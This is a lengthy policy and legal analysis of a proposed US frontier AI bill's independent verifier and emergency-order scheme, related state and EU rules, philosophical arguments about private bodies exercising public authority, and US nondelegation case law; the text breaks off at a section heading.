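Suppose a model has expected benefits of $200 billion and a 1% chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster. The expected loss is $100 billion, so the model passes. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the expected loss rises to $300 billion and the model fails. Nobody can currently estimate the probability of an unprecedented accident to within a factor of three, so two competent verifiers could examine the same model and reach opposite conclusions. A developer free to choose between them would prefer the one that passes its model.

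The standard also allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, regardless of whether the people who benefit are the people at risk. A government might reasonably accept that tradeoff for some technologies and refuse it for others. Under the bill, a private firm would make the first decision, which raises both a constitutional and a practical question. The Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and reject a verifier's methods at the licensing stage, but the bill does not cap the risk that large enough benefits could justify.

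Fathom (2026) sees this single public standard as a strength because it holds developers and verifiers to the same goal without fixing a test method in law. King similarly argues that technical rules written for today's models would soon be out of date, while competing verifiers could improve their methods under the same statute. That is a good reason to keep test procedures out of the law, but a weaker reason to leave the acceptable level of risk open, since Congress could set that level and still let verifiers choose how to measure the risk.

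### From a verifier's finding to an emergency order

Suppose that, under the bill, a very large developer called Company A has a model on general sale. On day 0 its IVO delivers a regular report in which it finds that the model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons are weak and recommends closing a feature that lets customers fine-tune the model. Company A has until day 14 to describe its response, and it promises a partial fix in the next quarter. The IVO has seven more days to give a signed opinion on whether this is adequate, and concludes that it is not. By day 30 Company A must send the Under Secretary a summary that includes this opinion and publish a redacted copy of the report.

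The process may then stall, because the list of punishable violations does not include rejecting the IVO's advice. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation per day for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access or not filing the required responses. The Under Secretary could order another assessment. If the weak safeguards also broke the federal minimum rules for frameworks or Company A's own framework, the Under Secretary could act, but otherwise the feature stays open.

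On day 60 the IVO learns that outsiders have used fine-tuning to remove the safeguards. It decides that the model now poses an imminent catastrophic risk, so it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but alone decides whether to issue an order.

Suppose that on day 65 the Secretary serves a provisional order suspending sales of the model. The Secretary would normally have to give Company A notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this step if the danger is too pressing and must then explain why in writing. The order takes effect at once. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on the model's outputs, unless the order exempts them. The Secretary could extend it to Company A's internal use.

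Company A has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that adequate evidence supports the order. The provisional order expires after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. If Company A waits until day 75 to request the hearing and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, the decision comes on day 105. The provisional order expires on day 110, which leaves five days to issue a final order.

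A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with a new finding for each renewal. Company A can ask a court to review the order itself only at this stage. Before then, it can sue only on the grounds that the law is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington, D.C. would hear the case and could set aside the order if it was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Company A might therefore lose six weeks of sales before any judge considered the evidence.

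If Company A ignored the order, it would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day. Anyone who wilfully broke the order, or directed others to, could go to prison for up to ten years. The IVO would keep its licence because it had reported the weakness and recommended a remedy that would have worked. If the IVO had missed the fine-tuning problem in its first report, the Under Secretary might have had to revoke its licence, and Company A would have needed a new verifier during an emergency.

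### Late intervention and a thin office

The stall after day 30 is the main weakness in the case. Fathom welcomed the bill but asked for more ways to make companies close known gaps early "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". King, by contrast, approves of the Commerce Department setting licensing criteria and stepping in only when a catastrophe is imminent. Even an ignored report would be public in redacted form. Because developers get no immunity, it could also be damaging evidence in a lawsuit, although a lawsuit would compensate people only after a catastrophe had happened.

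The definitions may allow earlier action than Fathom fears. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material risk of disaster. On a literal reading, the risk could be present as soon as a model could give serious help with a weapon, well before anyone tried to build one. But a Secretary reluctant to act could still insist on signs of an actual attack. The sponsors could settle this by adding a power to order specific repairs when an IVO's warning goes unheeded.

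The bill would also limit political use of the emergency power. Section 8 would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This provision responds to episodes like the June 2026 export order against Anthropic's models. A similar order would still be possible, because an official could cite another ground, such as trade or general national security. The developer would then have to persuade a court that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

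Much depends on the Under Secretary's office, which the bill creates in a single line of its definitions. The Secretary would appoint the Under Secretary without Senate confirmation. The office would have 180 days to write rules on developers' frameworks, on licensing IVOs and on which changes to a model or framework count as significant. It would receive incident reports, examine verifiers' plans and decide on revocations. But the bill authorises no money for the office and doesn't let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. The only fees it could collect would cover the cost of registering large developers.

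The discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have written CAISI into law and authorised $100 million a year for it from fiscal 2027 to 2029, FedScoop reported. The bill itself does not mention CAISI. King thinks a measurement body need not be the regulator, but still wants Congress to fund CAISI heavily so that it can supply methods to officials and verifiers. Without such support, the Under Secretary would license verifiers whose work the office could not reproduce.

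Under the bill's timetable, a weak office could delay developers' duty to hire an IVO, because the duty begins up to a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first IVO with room for a client. If the office never granted a licence, the duty would never begin. Even if it finished its rules on time and granted a licence the same day, developers could wait until about 18 months after enactment to hire one.

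### Preemption and the bill's prospects

In return for the new federal duties, Section 9 would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still pass generally applicable laws, regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, the clause targets existing frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. However, a court could read the word "new" as protecting obligations already in force.

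The preemption clause has no delayed start, so it would apply on enactment. Large developers, however, would have up to a year before they had to publish a federal framework or undergo a compliance audit. States could therefore lose the power to enforce their rules before the federal replacements took effect.

The sponsors' June draft would have preempted state regulation of model development for three years, and King reports that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption clause won over some critics. King quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, who had called the draft "net-negative as written" and later called the new bill "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced".

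The bill has made little formal progress. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the bill was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on the day it was introduced. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that in September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might reach the House floor in December. Any bill that has not passed lapses in January 2027, when the new Congress begins with Democrats in control of both houses.

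Trahan is preparing a different version for that Congress. On November 19 her office released an outline that would make federal law a floor and let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the rewrite would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

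A floor would solve the timing problem for any state law stricter than the federal one, but it would sacrifice much of the uniformity that companies want from a federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the further question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective. A state might require more frequent audits but let the developer redact more of the results, and lawyers could argue for years over whether that law is more protective.

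### What the states have enacted

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors on September 9, 2026. SB 813 creates a voluntary IVO status, and AB 1405 sets compulsory rules for a wider group of auditors. Fathom was the source of SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The final law is much weaker than the schemes Fathom and Ball proposed.

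According to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, an early version of the bill would have let private bodies certify AI systems and could have protected the developers of certified models from liability. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops that protection and makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system. A developer can show a jury a good audit, and the injured person can argue that the audit missed the danger or that the developer ignored its findings. Under the law, no developer has to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit to operate in California.

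The state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for IVOs and the procedures for suspending or ending their status. Those procedures must cover poor standards, misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, missing records, doubtful conduct and lapses in cybersecurity. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, SB 813 does not make any of these an automatic ground for removal, so officials have more room to correct a verifier's problems without ending its status. Officials will also have less reason to hesitate to revoke that status, because a developer whose IVO loses it can legally continue without one.

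SB 813 is more explicit than the federal bill about payment. An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result. This prevents a developer from openly paying for a favorable result, but the developer could still switch to a more lenient IVO.

AB 1405 is compulsory for auditors but not for developers. From January 1, 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit needed for compliance with California's AI laws must first register with the state. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, registered auditors must keep their reports for ten years, may not evaluate their own earlier work, and may not assign anyone who was responsible for the same subject at the audited company within the previous 12 months. The public will be able to report misconduct, and the state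 agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer it for prosecution or other enforcement.

Legislators softened one of the independence rules. Earlier texts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) would have barred an auditor from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit. The final law forbids seeking or accepting such a job only while the auditor is working on the audit. Experts are few and developers pay very high salaries, so an auditor who hopes to be hired by the company later may be inclined to be lenient.

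The two laws make outside auditors more trustworthy but do not oblige a developer to use one. Governor Newsom may want to go further. On September 18 he issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. Mondaq reports that the order also raises the possibility of placing IVOs inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify.

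Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July, requires major frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, according to Fox-Sowell (2026), in *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*. California has no such requirement, but it has a system for designating expert verifiers, which Illinois lacks. Connecticut has chosen a pilot, and Virginia has chosen a study whose report was due on November 1, 2026.

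The federal bill's preemption clause covers obligations on developers, so it could override Illinois's audit requirement but would probably not affect most of SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate auditors. Under the original FRONTIER Act, California could still designate verifiers but could not require a frontier developer to hire one. Under Trahan's floor, Illinois could keep its requirement if it was stricter than the federal one.

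### The European Union's direct powers

The EU's AI Act relies much less on private verifiers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American bill's threshold. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, and can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice. Developers do much of the routine work in Europe as well, but a public authority can check it without going through a firm that the developer selected.

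That authority is the European Commission, the EU's executive, whose enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents under Article 91. If those are not enough to establish compliance, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can require access through the model's programming interface or to the source code, and it may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation on its behalf. This still uses private expertise, but the Commission chooses the experts and defines their task, so they don't risk losing a developer's business by being strict.

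The EU AI Act also lets regulators act on a known weakness during the period when the FRONTIER Act would not. Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its obligations, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model, without having to show that a catastrophe is imminent. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion. At the FRONTIER Act's ordinary penalty of $1 million a day, a single violation would have to continue for more than four years to incur the same amount.

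These powers are stronger on paper than anything in the American bill except an emergency order, but the Commission needs the expertise to use them. It has to recognise a weak safety assessment, decide when to investigate and defend its conclusions against companies that know their models far better.

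## Political philosophy on private bodies exercising public authority

A private body might have all the expertise a government lacks and still be the wrong body to decide. Philosophers have argued since at least the seventeenth century about whether a public authority may hand its powers to someone else, and several have recently asked this about private companies. Their arguments matter most when deciding how much catastrophic risk a model's benefits justify. A developer that regulates itself makes this judgement alone, whereas under the FRONTIER Act a licensed verifier would make it first.

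The decision mixes facts with values. The Act's comparison of benefits with risk leaves open how heavily harm should count. If B stands for a model's expected benefits, q for the probability of a disaster and H for its cost, someone must choose a weight w for harm, and the model passes if

B > w × qH.

If the expected benefits are $200 billion and the expected loss is $100 billion, the model passes when w is below 2 and fails when it is above 2. Better testing can improve the estimate of q but cannot determine w, which depends on how much worse a society considers ruin than a missed gain, and on whether some people may profit from a risk that others bear. Even H involves a value judgement, because it puts a price on lives.

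### Locke on delegated power

John Locke's *Second Treatise* (1689) contains the classic argument against passing on public power. Section 141 is about legislatures:

1. A legislature has only the power that the people granted it.
2. The people granted it a power to make laws, which does not include a power to make new lawmakers.
3. So the legislature cannot transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else.

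Section 212 adds that people need not obey laws made by someone they never appointed to make them.

Locke also treats government as a trust. Trustees hold power for a purpose, and if they plainly neglect or oppose that purpose, they forfeit the power, which returns to the people who gave it. Locke argues that a legislature breaches its trust if it gives others absolute power over people's lives and property. On this view, a government that knowingly left an abused mandate in place would also breach its own trust.

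Whether section 141 of Locke's Second Treatise rules out a private verifier depends on how much the legislature has already decided. A firm hired to check models against a maximum risk set by Congress would be applying a law, but it would be writing part of the rule if Congress required only that benefits outweigh risks and left w unspecified. A defender could reply that Congress keeps its power because it can always amend the statute. Locke gives no test for how vague an instruction can be before it becomes a transfer of legislative power, and courts have had trouble with the same question.

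Locke's argument also applies to public agencies. If Congress may not leave a big question to a private firm, it may not leave it to an official in the Commerce Department either. The argument therefore gives legislatures a reason to decide the big questions themselves, but no reason to prefer officials to companies for the remaining ones.

### Acts that only officials can perform

Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel, two Israeli legal scholars, do give such a reason. Dorfman and Harel (2024), in *Inherently Public Goods*, argue that private bodies cannot provide certain goods even in principle. The steps are as follows:

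1. Some goods have their value only if the public itself provides them. Criminal punishment is one, because it expresses the community's condemnation, and a private party cannot condemn on the community's behalf.
2. An act is the public's own only if the person performing it defers to the public's point of view.
3. Instructions alone cannot secure this deference, because public tasks leave too much to discretion. The person must belong to a group of officials who work out together what the public interest requires, and politicians must be able to step in and redirect them.
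4. Private contractors normally work outside any such practice.
5. So a contractor cannot provide these goods, even if it does exactly what an official would have done.

Their two main examples are punishment and war. They offer no complete list, so each further good needs its own argument. Accepting a risk of mass death in return for economic growth looks much like a decision about war. Citizens might tolerate the risk if their own representatives had accepted it, but reasonably resent it if a company had accepted it for them. However, the law already allows private parties to impose risks on strangers within limits, for example by flying aircraft or running chemical plants. The argument is therefore most convincing when applied to setting those limits. It has little force for testing, because a count of how often a model's safeguards fail is equally useful whoever does the counting.

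Dorfman and Harel (2015), in *Against Privatization as Such*, argue that handing many services to private bodies weakens citizens' sense of shared responsibility, even when those bodies can provide the services perfectly well. Assessing one service at a time does not reveal this loss. The loss counts against delegation but does not rule out any particular case.

In *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, the American law professor Alexander Volokh (2026) finds a gap in Dorfman and Harel's argument. He points out that they accept independent agencies, such as election commissions, which politicians cannot direct. They distinguish these agencies from contractors by saying that an agency's officials hold "a mandate from the polity" whereas a contractor holds "a right against the polity". On their account, the public may withdraw an official's freedom because it exists only to serve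 the public, but a contractor has acquired a right to act within the agreed limits.

Volokh answers that this depends on the contract. A government can write a contract that it can end at any time without penalty, but it must usually pass a new statute to rein in an independent agency. A contractor hired on such terms may therefore be under closer political control than a public commission. This argument is the best philosophical support for revocable mandates, though it assumes that the government could manage without the contractor.

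### Acting for the wrong reasons

In *The Privatized State* (2020), Chiara Cordelli, a political philosopher at the University of Chicago, raises a different objection, about the reasons on which a delegate acts. She starts from Kant's idea of freedom as independence, which holds that people are free when their ability to pursue their own ends does not depend on someone else's private will. A state may bind them only if it acts on a will they all share, so anyone who uses the state's discretion must do so in everyone's name.

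The philosopher Arthur Ripstein holds that a delegate acts for the public by having valid authority and staying within its mandate, whatever its attitude. Most verification schemes rely on something similar, since they check conduct rather than motives. Cordelli, in *Privatization, Representation, and Accountability*, tests the idea on invented cases. In one, voters instruct lawmakers to pass a law that will create 1,000 jobs. The lawmakers do not intend to pass it until wealthy donors promise them favours for passing the identical law. They pass it, the jobs appear, and the donors never deliver the favours. The lawmakers have kept to their mandate but carried out the donors' will rather than the voters'.

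Cordelli does not demand pure motives. An official who works only for the salary still represents the public, because nothing in the role forbids wanting to be paid. But a foreign spy who does an official's job impeccably to avoid discovery does not, because the role rules out the spy's reason for doing it. This leads to the following argument:

1. A delegate exercises public power legitimately only if it acts in the public's name.
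2. To act in the public's name, it must act for reasons that its mandate does not exclude.
3. A democratic state may not coerce people for private purposes, so it cannot authorise a delegate to do so.
4. A company's managers owe duties to its shareholders, and they let those duties guide choices that the mandate leaves open.
5. So the company lacks the standing to make those choices, even if it breaks no term of its contract.

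Cordelli's real example is WorkOpts, a firm that American states hired to run welfare services. Its contract required it to serve 1,200 people, including some who were hard to place, and to find jobs for 10% of the total. It also had to make an 8% profit. The managers cut the time caseworkers spent on each person and concentrated on people who were easy to employ. WorkOpts met both targets, but none of the hard-to-place people found a job.

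A developer deciding what risk its own model's benefits justify would have far more discretion than WorkOpts had. It could take a generous view of the benefits and a relaxed view of w, and still comply with a statute that requires only a favourable balance. An outside verifier that hopes to keep its client has a weaker version of the same problem. A nonprofit verifier founded to slow AI down or speed it up would also bring a private purpose to a public decision.

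Competition doesn't remove this objection. In his review of the book, *The Privatized State, Output Legitimacy, and Market Structure*, Pietro Maffettone suggests that people applying for benefits might have more power if they could choose among twenty private assessors than if they faced a single government office. Cordelli answers in *The Privatized State: A Reply to My Critics* (2024) that having ten benefactors makes it easier to escape an abusive one but still leaves a person dependent on private will. Competition among AI verifiers would do even less for the public, because the developers, rather than the people exposed to the risk, would choose the verifier.

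Volokh objects that public employees have private motives too, such as a preference for an easy life or a taste for power. Cordelli answers that we call it corruption when public officials act on such motives, whereas a company that pursues profit is working as intended. The difference is real, but her argument compares actual companies with ideal governments. Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, so it is not obvious that a decision by the present American government would be made in everyone's name.

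Public experts may also be hard to reconcile with democracy. Stilz, in *Kantian democracy and public administration*, argues that Cordelli's theory leaves too much room for rule by those who are wiser about what justice demands. A panel of government scientists that chose w would be public and competent, but citizens would have little part in the choice. Cordelli's remedy is to add citizens, chosen by lot from those affected, to the boards of public agencies and let them veto regulations. Cordelli argues that a citizen can recognise a biased history syllabus without being able to write a good one. Similarly, a citizens' panel could reject a proposed level of risk without knowing how to attack a model's safeguards, provided someone explained the test results honestly.

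### Public duties by contract

Jody Freeman, an American scholar of administrative law, argues in *Extending Public Law Norms Through Privatization* (2003) that a government can require fairness, openness and other public-law duties as a condition of a contract. Privatisation can thus extend these duties to private bodies that would otherwise not have them. Volokh turns this into a general reply to the philosophers. If the problem with private decision makers is that they lack certain duties, and a contract or statute can impose those duties, then the problem is badly designed delegation, not delegation itself.

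Cordelli responds that few firms would want the work on such terms, and that a firm acting only for public purposes, under public procedures, would no longer be private in the sense that matters. Volokh readily accepts this, since both sides could then support the same arrangement under different names. Volokh imagines a company that trains civil servants cheaply and rents them to agencies. The civil servants take orders only from the agency, and the company profits from the lower cost of training.

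A version of this could work for frontier AI. Engineers employed by a developer could work inside CAISI, giving the government their expertise while its officials directed the work and kept the authority to make decisions. The engineers might still be lenient with a company they expected to return to, so they should probably not test their own employer's models.

A contract could forbid the mandate holder from counting its own revenue as a benefit when it decides what risk is acceptable, and require it to publish its reasons and hear objections. But nobody could observe whether its managers had actually ignored revenue. Cordelli accepts that outsiders cannot observe motives and would rely instead on institutional features such as a duty of loyalty, secure tenure and limits on lobbying. A government could give an outside verifier most of these features by funding it publicly and assigning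 its clients. It could hardly do the same for a developer, because the developer's directors owe their loyalty to the company that sells the model.

Freeman's approach also depends on bargaining power. Volokh assumes that a government can announce its terms and wait for someone to accept them. This is realistic for prisons and welfare offices, and perhaps for outside verifiers. But if the mandate is to test a model during training from inside the company, the company is the only possible bidder.

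Cordelli further argues that outsourcing is self-reinforcing. As officials stop doing a job, they lose the knowledge they need to supervise it, and the staff who still have that knowledge leave for better pay. Volokh replies that people who cannot paint can still tell whether a house painter has done well. They can judge the painter only because they can see the result. If a verifier reports that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a supervisor has no comparable result to inspect and must know enough to judge the verifier's method.

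### Public outcomes and private methods

Hadfield and Clark would have the government make the political choice of which outcomes to require and let the private regulator choose only how to achieve them. In their view, setting the outcomes publicly makes the delegation legitimate. Otherwise the arrangement has a "democratic deficit", which adding consumer groups to industry committees would not fix, because private participants would still be deciding public questions.

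Choosing a method can also mean choosing a value. Hadfield and Clark give the example of a 2021 report by the International Organization for Standardization that lists statistical measures of bias for engineers to use. Courts assess discrimination through contested ideas such as intent and disparate impact, which they apply to the facts of a case. An engineer who picks one measure over another has therefore decided part of what fairness means, perhaps without noticing.

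Where results are easy to measure, a government can make the political decisions itself and leave the testing to a private body. Hadfield and Clark describe a Chinese standard under which a chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. By setting these numbers, the state decides how much usefulness it will give up for control. A private laboratory could then run the test without making any political decisions beyond those already built into the choice of questions. China did not set these numbers democratically, but a democracy could also set such numbers.

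Regulators have no such results to measure for catastrophic risk, so Hadfield and Clark's standard for biological weapons relies on experts' "high confidence" in a model's safety. Suppose the public limit is that no more than 0.12% of attacks may succeed, and testers make 3,000 independent attempts without success. They can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.10%, so the model passes if the standard requires 95% confidence. If it requires 99%, the model fails, because the same data show only that the rate is below about 0.15%. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that the strength of evidence we should require depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Choosing the confidence level is therefore partly a value judgement, although it looks like a technical decision.

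The decision about a model can be divided along these lines:

| Question | What settles it | Who could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| How often do the safeguards fail under attack? | Tests | A private tester, if someone else can repeat the work |
| How likely is a disaster after release? | Tests and expert judgement | Private experts, who give a range and state their assumptions |
| Which benefits and harms count, and to whom? | Values | A legislature |
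| How confident must the testers be? | Values, with statistical advice | A public body, before the tests begin |
| How much risk is a given benefit worth? | Values | A legislature, or a public body under its direction |

Estimating the chance of a disaster is the least clear-cut of these tasks, because honest estimates vary widely and choosing one practically decides the case. Private experts should therefore report the whole range, and public authorities should set a rule in advance for which end of it to use.

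Politicians may dislike such rules because they would have to state openly what risk of mass death they accept. But it can be done. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that nearby residents' risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their total risk from other accidents. A similar number for AI would be much harder to check, because AI developers lack the decades of data on component failures that reactor engineers had. That lack of data makes q hard to estimate, but it does not justify letting a private body choose w.

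### Whether a power to revoke is enough

The philosopher Philip Pettit's theory of freedom helps to show when a government that has delegated too much can correct the problem by revoking the mandate. For Pettit, a person is unfree when someone else has arbitrary power to interfere in their choices, which he calls domination. A slave whose kind master never interferes is still dominated, because the master could interfere. By the same reasoning, a developer with unchecked power to release dangerous models dominates the public even if it uses that power responsibly, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

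Pettit's point about unused power applies to the government too. If a developer knows that the government would revoke its mandate for a serious breach, the government controls the developer even if it never revokes the mandate. A record of no revocations may therefore mean either that the developer behaves well because it expects to lose the mandate otherwise, or that the government could not manage without the developer. Smaller sanctions and occasional trial handovers to another tester would help to show which is true.

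The power to revoke a mandate can itself be a form of domination. A minister who could end a verifier's mandate at will could also press it to pass a friend's model or fail a rival's, and the public would gain nothing by exchanging one arbitrary power for another. The government should therefore revoke mandates only on published grounds, with reasons and a right of appeal. Because a bad verifier should not keep working during a long appeal, the government also needs the power to suspend it immediately and justify the suspension afterwards.

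Even when revocation is fair and credible, it mainly affects future decisions. Pettit relies heavily on citizens' ability to contest what their government does, but contesting a model's release is little use after it has caused a catastrophe. The public therefore needs to be able to challenge the level of acceptable risk before anyone applies it to a model.

Cordelli doubts that revocability is enough even in principle. Suppose a people votes for a constitution that allows a dictator to rule for certain periods, and keeps the right to revise it periodically. Cordelli thinks Pettit's theory cannot easily explain what is wrong with this. On Cordelli's view, the citizens are still passive subjects between revisions, and they could not validly authorise a master at all. A defender of Pettit could reply that the dictator's power is arbitrary during those periods and so counts as domination. Either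 way, a developer that set its own level of acceptable risk between annual reviews would not be acting for the public merely because it could lose its mandate at the next review.

### Agents and trustees

Making a mandate easy to revoke can also make a government's promises less believable, as the political scientist Giandomenico Majone explains in *Two Logics of Delegation* (2001). When governments delegate to save effort or obtain expertise, they want an agent who does what they would have done themselves, and they keep the power to instruct and recall it. At other times they delegate to make a promise believable. For example, a government that might be tempted to cut interest rates before an election gives the decision to an independent central bank. The bank is a trustee, useful because ministers cannot overrule it.

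A body that tests models is an agent in Majone's sense, and the government loses nothing by being able to replace it. Deciding how much risk is acceptable is more like setting interest rates. A government may promise to block dangerous models and then relent when a national champion needs to release one or a rival country pulls ahead. An independent body with a fixed threshold would make the promise more credible.

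But a trustee helps only if it doesn't share the temptation it is meant to resist. Central bank governors, for example, don't have to win the next election. A developer wants to launch more than the government does, so giving it a secure mandate to judge the risk would strengthen the pressure to launch. A verifier that depends on developers for income would still not be a good trustee, though it would be better than the developer.

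An independent public body would suit Majone's purpose better, but it would again leave a decision about values to people whom voters cannot easily remove. A legislature could reduce that problem by setting the threshold itself and letting the body only apply it. The law could then allow the body's members to be dismissed for breaking their terms but not for making an unwelcome decision. This is close to Locke's idea of a trust, which ends when the trustee betrays its purpose. The dismissal rule works only if someone other than the minister who disliked the decision, such as a court, decides whether a member has broken the terms.

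## Constitutional limits on giving public power to private bodies

Legislatures have given private bodies power over coal mining, stockbroking and horse racing, and people subject to that power have often sued. The courts' rulings settle part of Locke's question about how much power a legislature may delegate.

In the United States, the private nondelegation doctrine bans giving a private body unsupervised governmental authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026). One source of the ban is the Constitution's division of federal power among three branches, none of which may pass its share to an outsider. The other is the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government to take liberty or property without due process of law. A company is unlikely to receive due process from a competitor that regulates it.

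### From coal prices to telephone charges

In 1935 Congress tried to stabilise the coal industry. Under its scheme, if the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal and the representatives of more than half its miners agreed on maximum working hours, those limits bound every producer. District agreements set minimum wages in a similar way, and companies that stayed out of the scheme paid a heavy tax. James Carter, the president of a coal company, sued the company to stop it from joining.

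In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers agree to wages that would bind others. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private persons instead of officials, and those persons' interests were often adverse to those of the companies they would bind. A large producer could agree to wages that would ruin a smaller one, and no agency could stop it.

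Congress replaced the law in 1937. Regional boards of producers could still propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could now approve, disapprove or modify them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance". Drafting the proposals still gave producers a good deal of influence.

*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet service. Carriers must pay into the fund, which a private nonprofit company runs for the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The company estimates the fund's expenses and reports the carriers' projected revenues, and the FCC then sets the share of revenue that each carrier owes. For example, if the company estimates expenses of $2.4 billion for a quarter and carriers expect revenues of $8 billion, the share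 is 30%, and a carrier with $100 million in revenue pays $30 million. If the company overestimates expenses by a tenth and nobody corrects it, that carrier pays $3 million too much.

The challengers argued that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's projections. The Court held that this would not matter as long as the company's recommendations "cannot go into effect without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". The FCC could revise the projections, and it appointed the company's board and approved its budget.

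The test therefore concerns an agency's legal power, not its competence, so an office as small as CAISI could satisfy it by signing a verifier's report that nobody on its staff could reproduce. A constitutional delegation can still provide very little oversight.

### Horse racing and review after the fact

The Supreme Court has not yet decided how this reasoning applies to a private body that punishes people. The leading dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit corporation. In 2020 Congress put it in charge of writing and enforcing national rules on doping and racetrack safety, under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The industry funds the Authority through fees, and five of its nine directors come from outside the industry.

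The first dispute was over the original law's requirement that the FTC approve any rule consistent with the statute, even if the FTC thought it unwise. When people objected to a rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it could not question the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the law for this reason in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, and three appeals courts, including the Fifth Circuit, accepted that this solved the problem.

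The courts have not agreed about enforcement. The Authority, or a private contractor working for it, can investigate a horse owner, demand records, search a barn and impose a fine without asking the FTC. The owner can then appeal to an administrative law judge and after that to the FTC, and each may consider the case afresh. But the penalty takes effect immediately unless the judge or the FTC suspends it.

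Judge Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, held for the Fifth Circuit that this review comes too late. Duncan imagines a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards. The enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the law. Many cases also end before any official sees them. Private investigators searched one woman's barn and her mother's car, the Authority fined her $55,000 and banned her from racing for four years, and she settled before the review was complete. By June 2026 the Authority listed more than 3,300 rulings. It can also ask a court for an injunction, and the statute gives the FTC no part in that decision.

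The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) upheld the same provisions. The challengers had attacked the law on its face, so they had to show it would be invalid in every application. The court thought they could not, because the FTC has the final say over a sanction and could write a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before any enforcement action. The Authority had also never used its power to sue.

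The two courts disagree about whether an agency controls a private body when it could take control but has not done so. *Consumers' Research* supports the Sixth Circuit's view, because the Supreme Court did not object that the FCC seldom used its power to reject the private administrator's figures. But those figures had no effect until the FCC acted, whereas the Authority's fines take effect before its agency acts. Duncan's account is closer to what an accused owner experiences, and the precedents do not clearly rule it out.

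The federal government wants the Supreme Court to reverse the Fifth Circuit. In the Oklahoma case, the *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026) describes the Authority as proposing rules and assisting the FTC. That description assumes the answer to the disputed question. The states challenging the law filed their own petition in May, as the Supreme Court's docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows. According to the Congressional Research Service, the petitions from both cases were still pending on September 8, 2026. The racing law remains in effect, though Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* notes that an injunction still blocks its enforcement in Louisiana.

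### FINRA and the SEC

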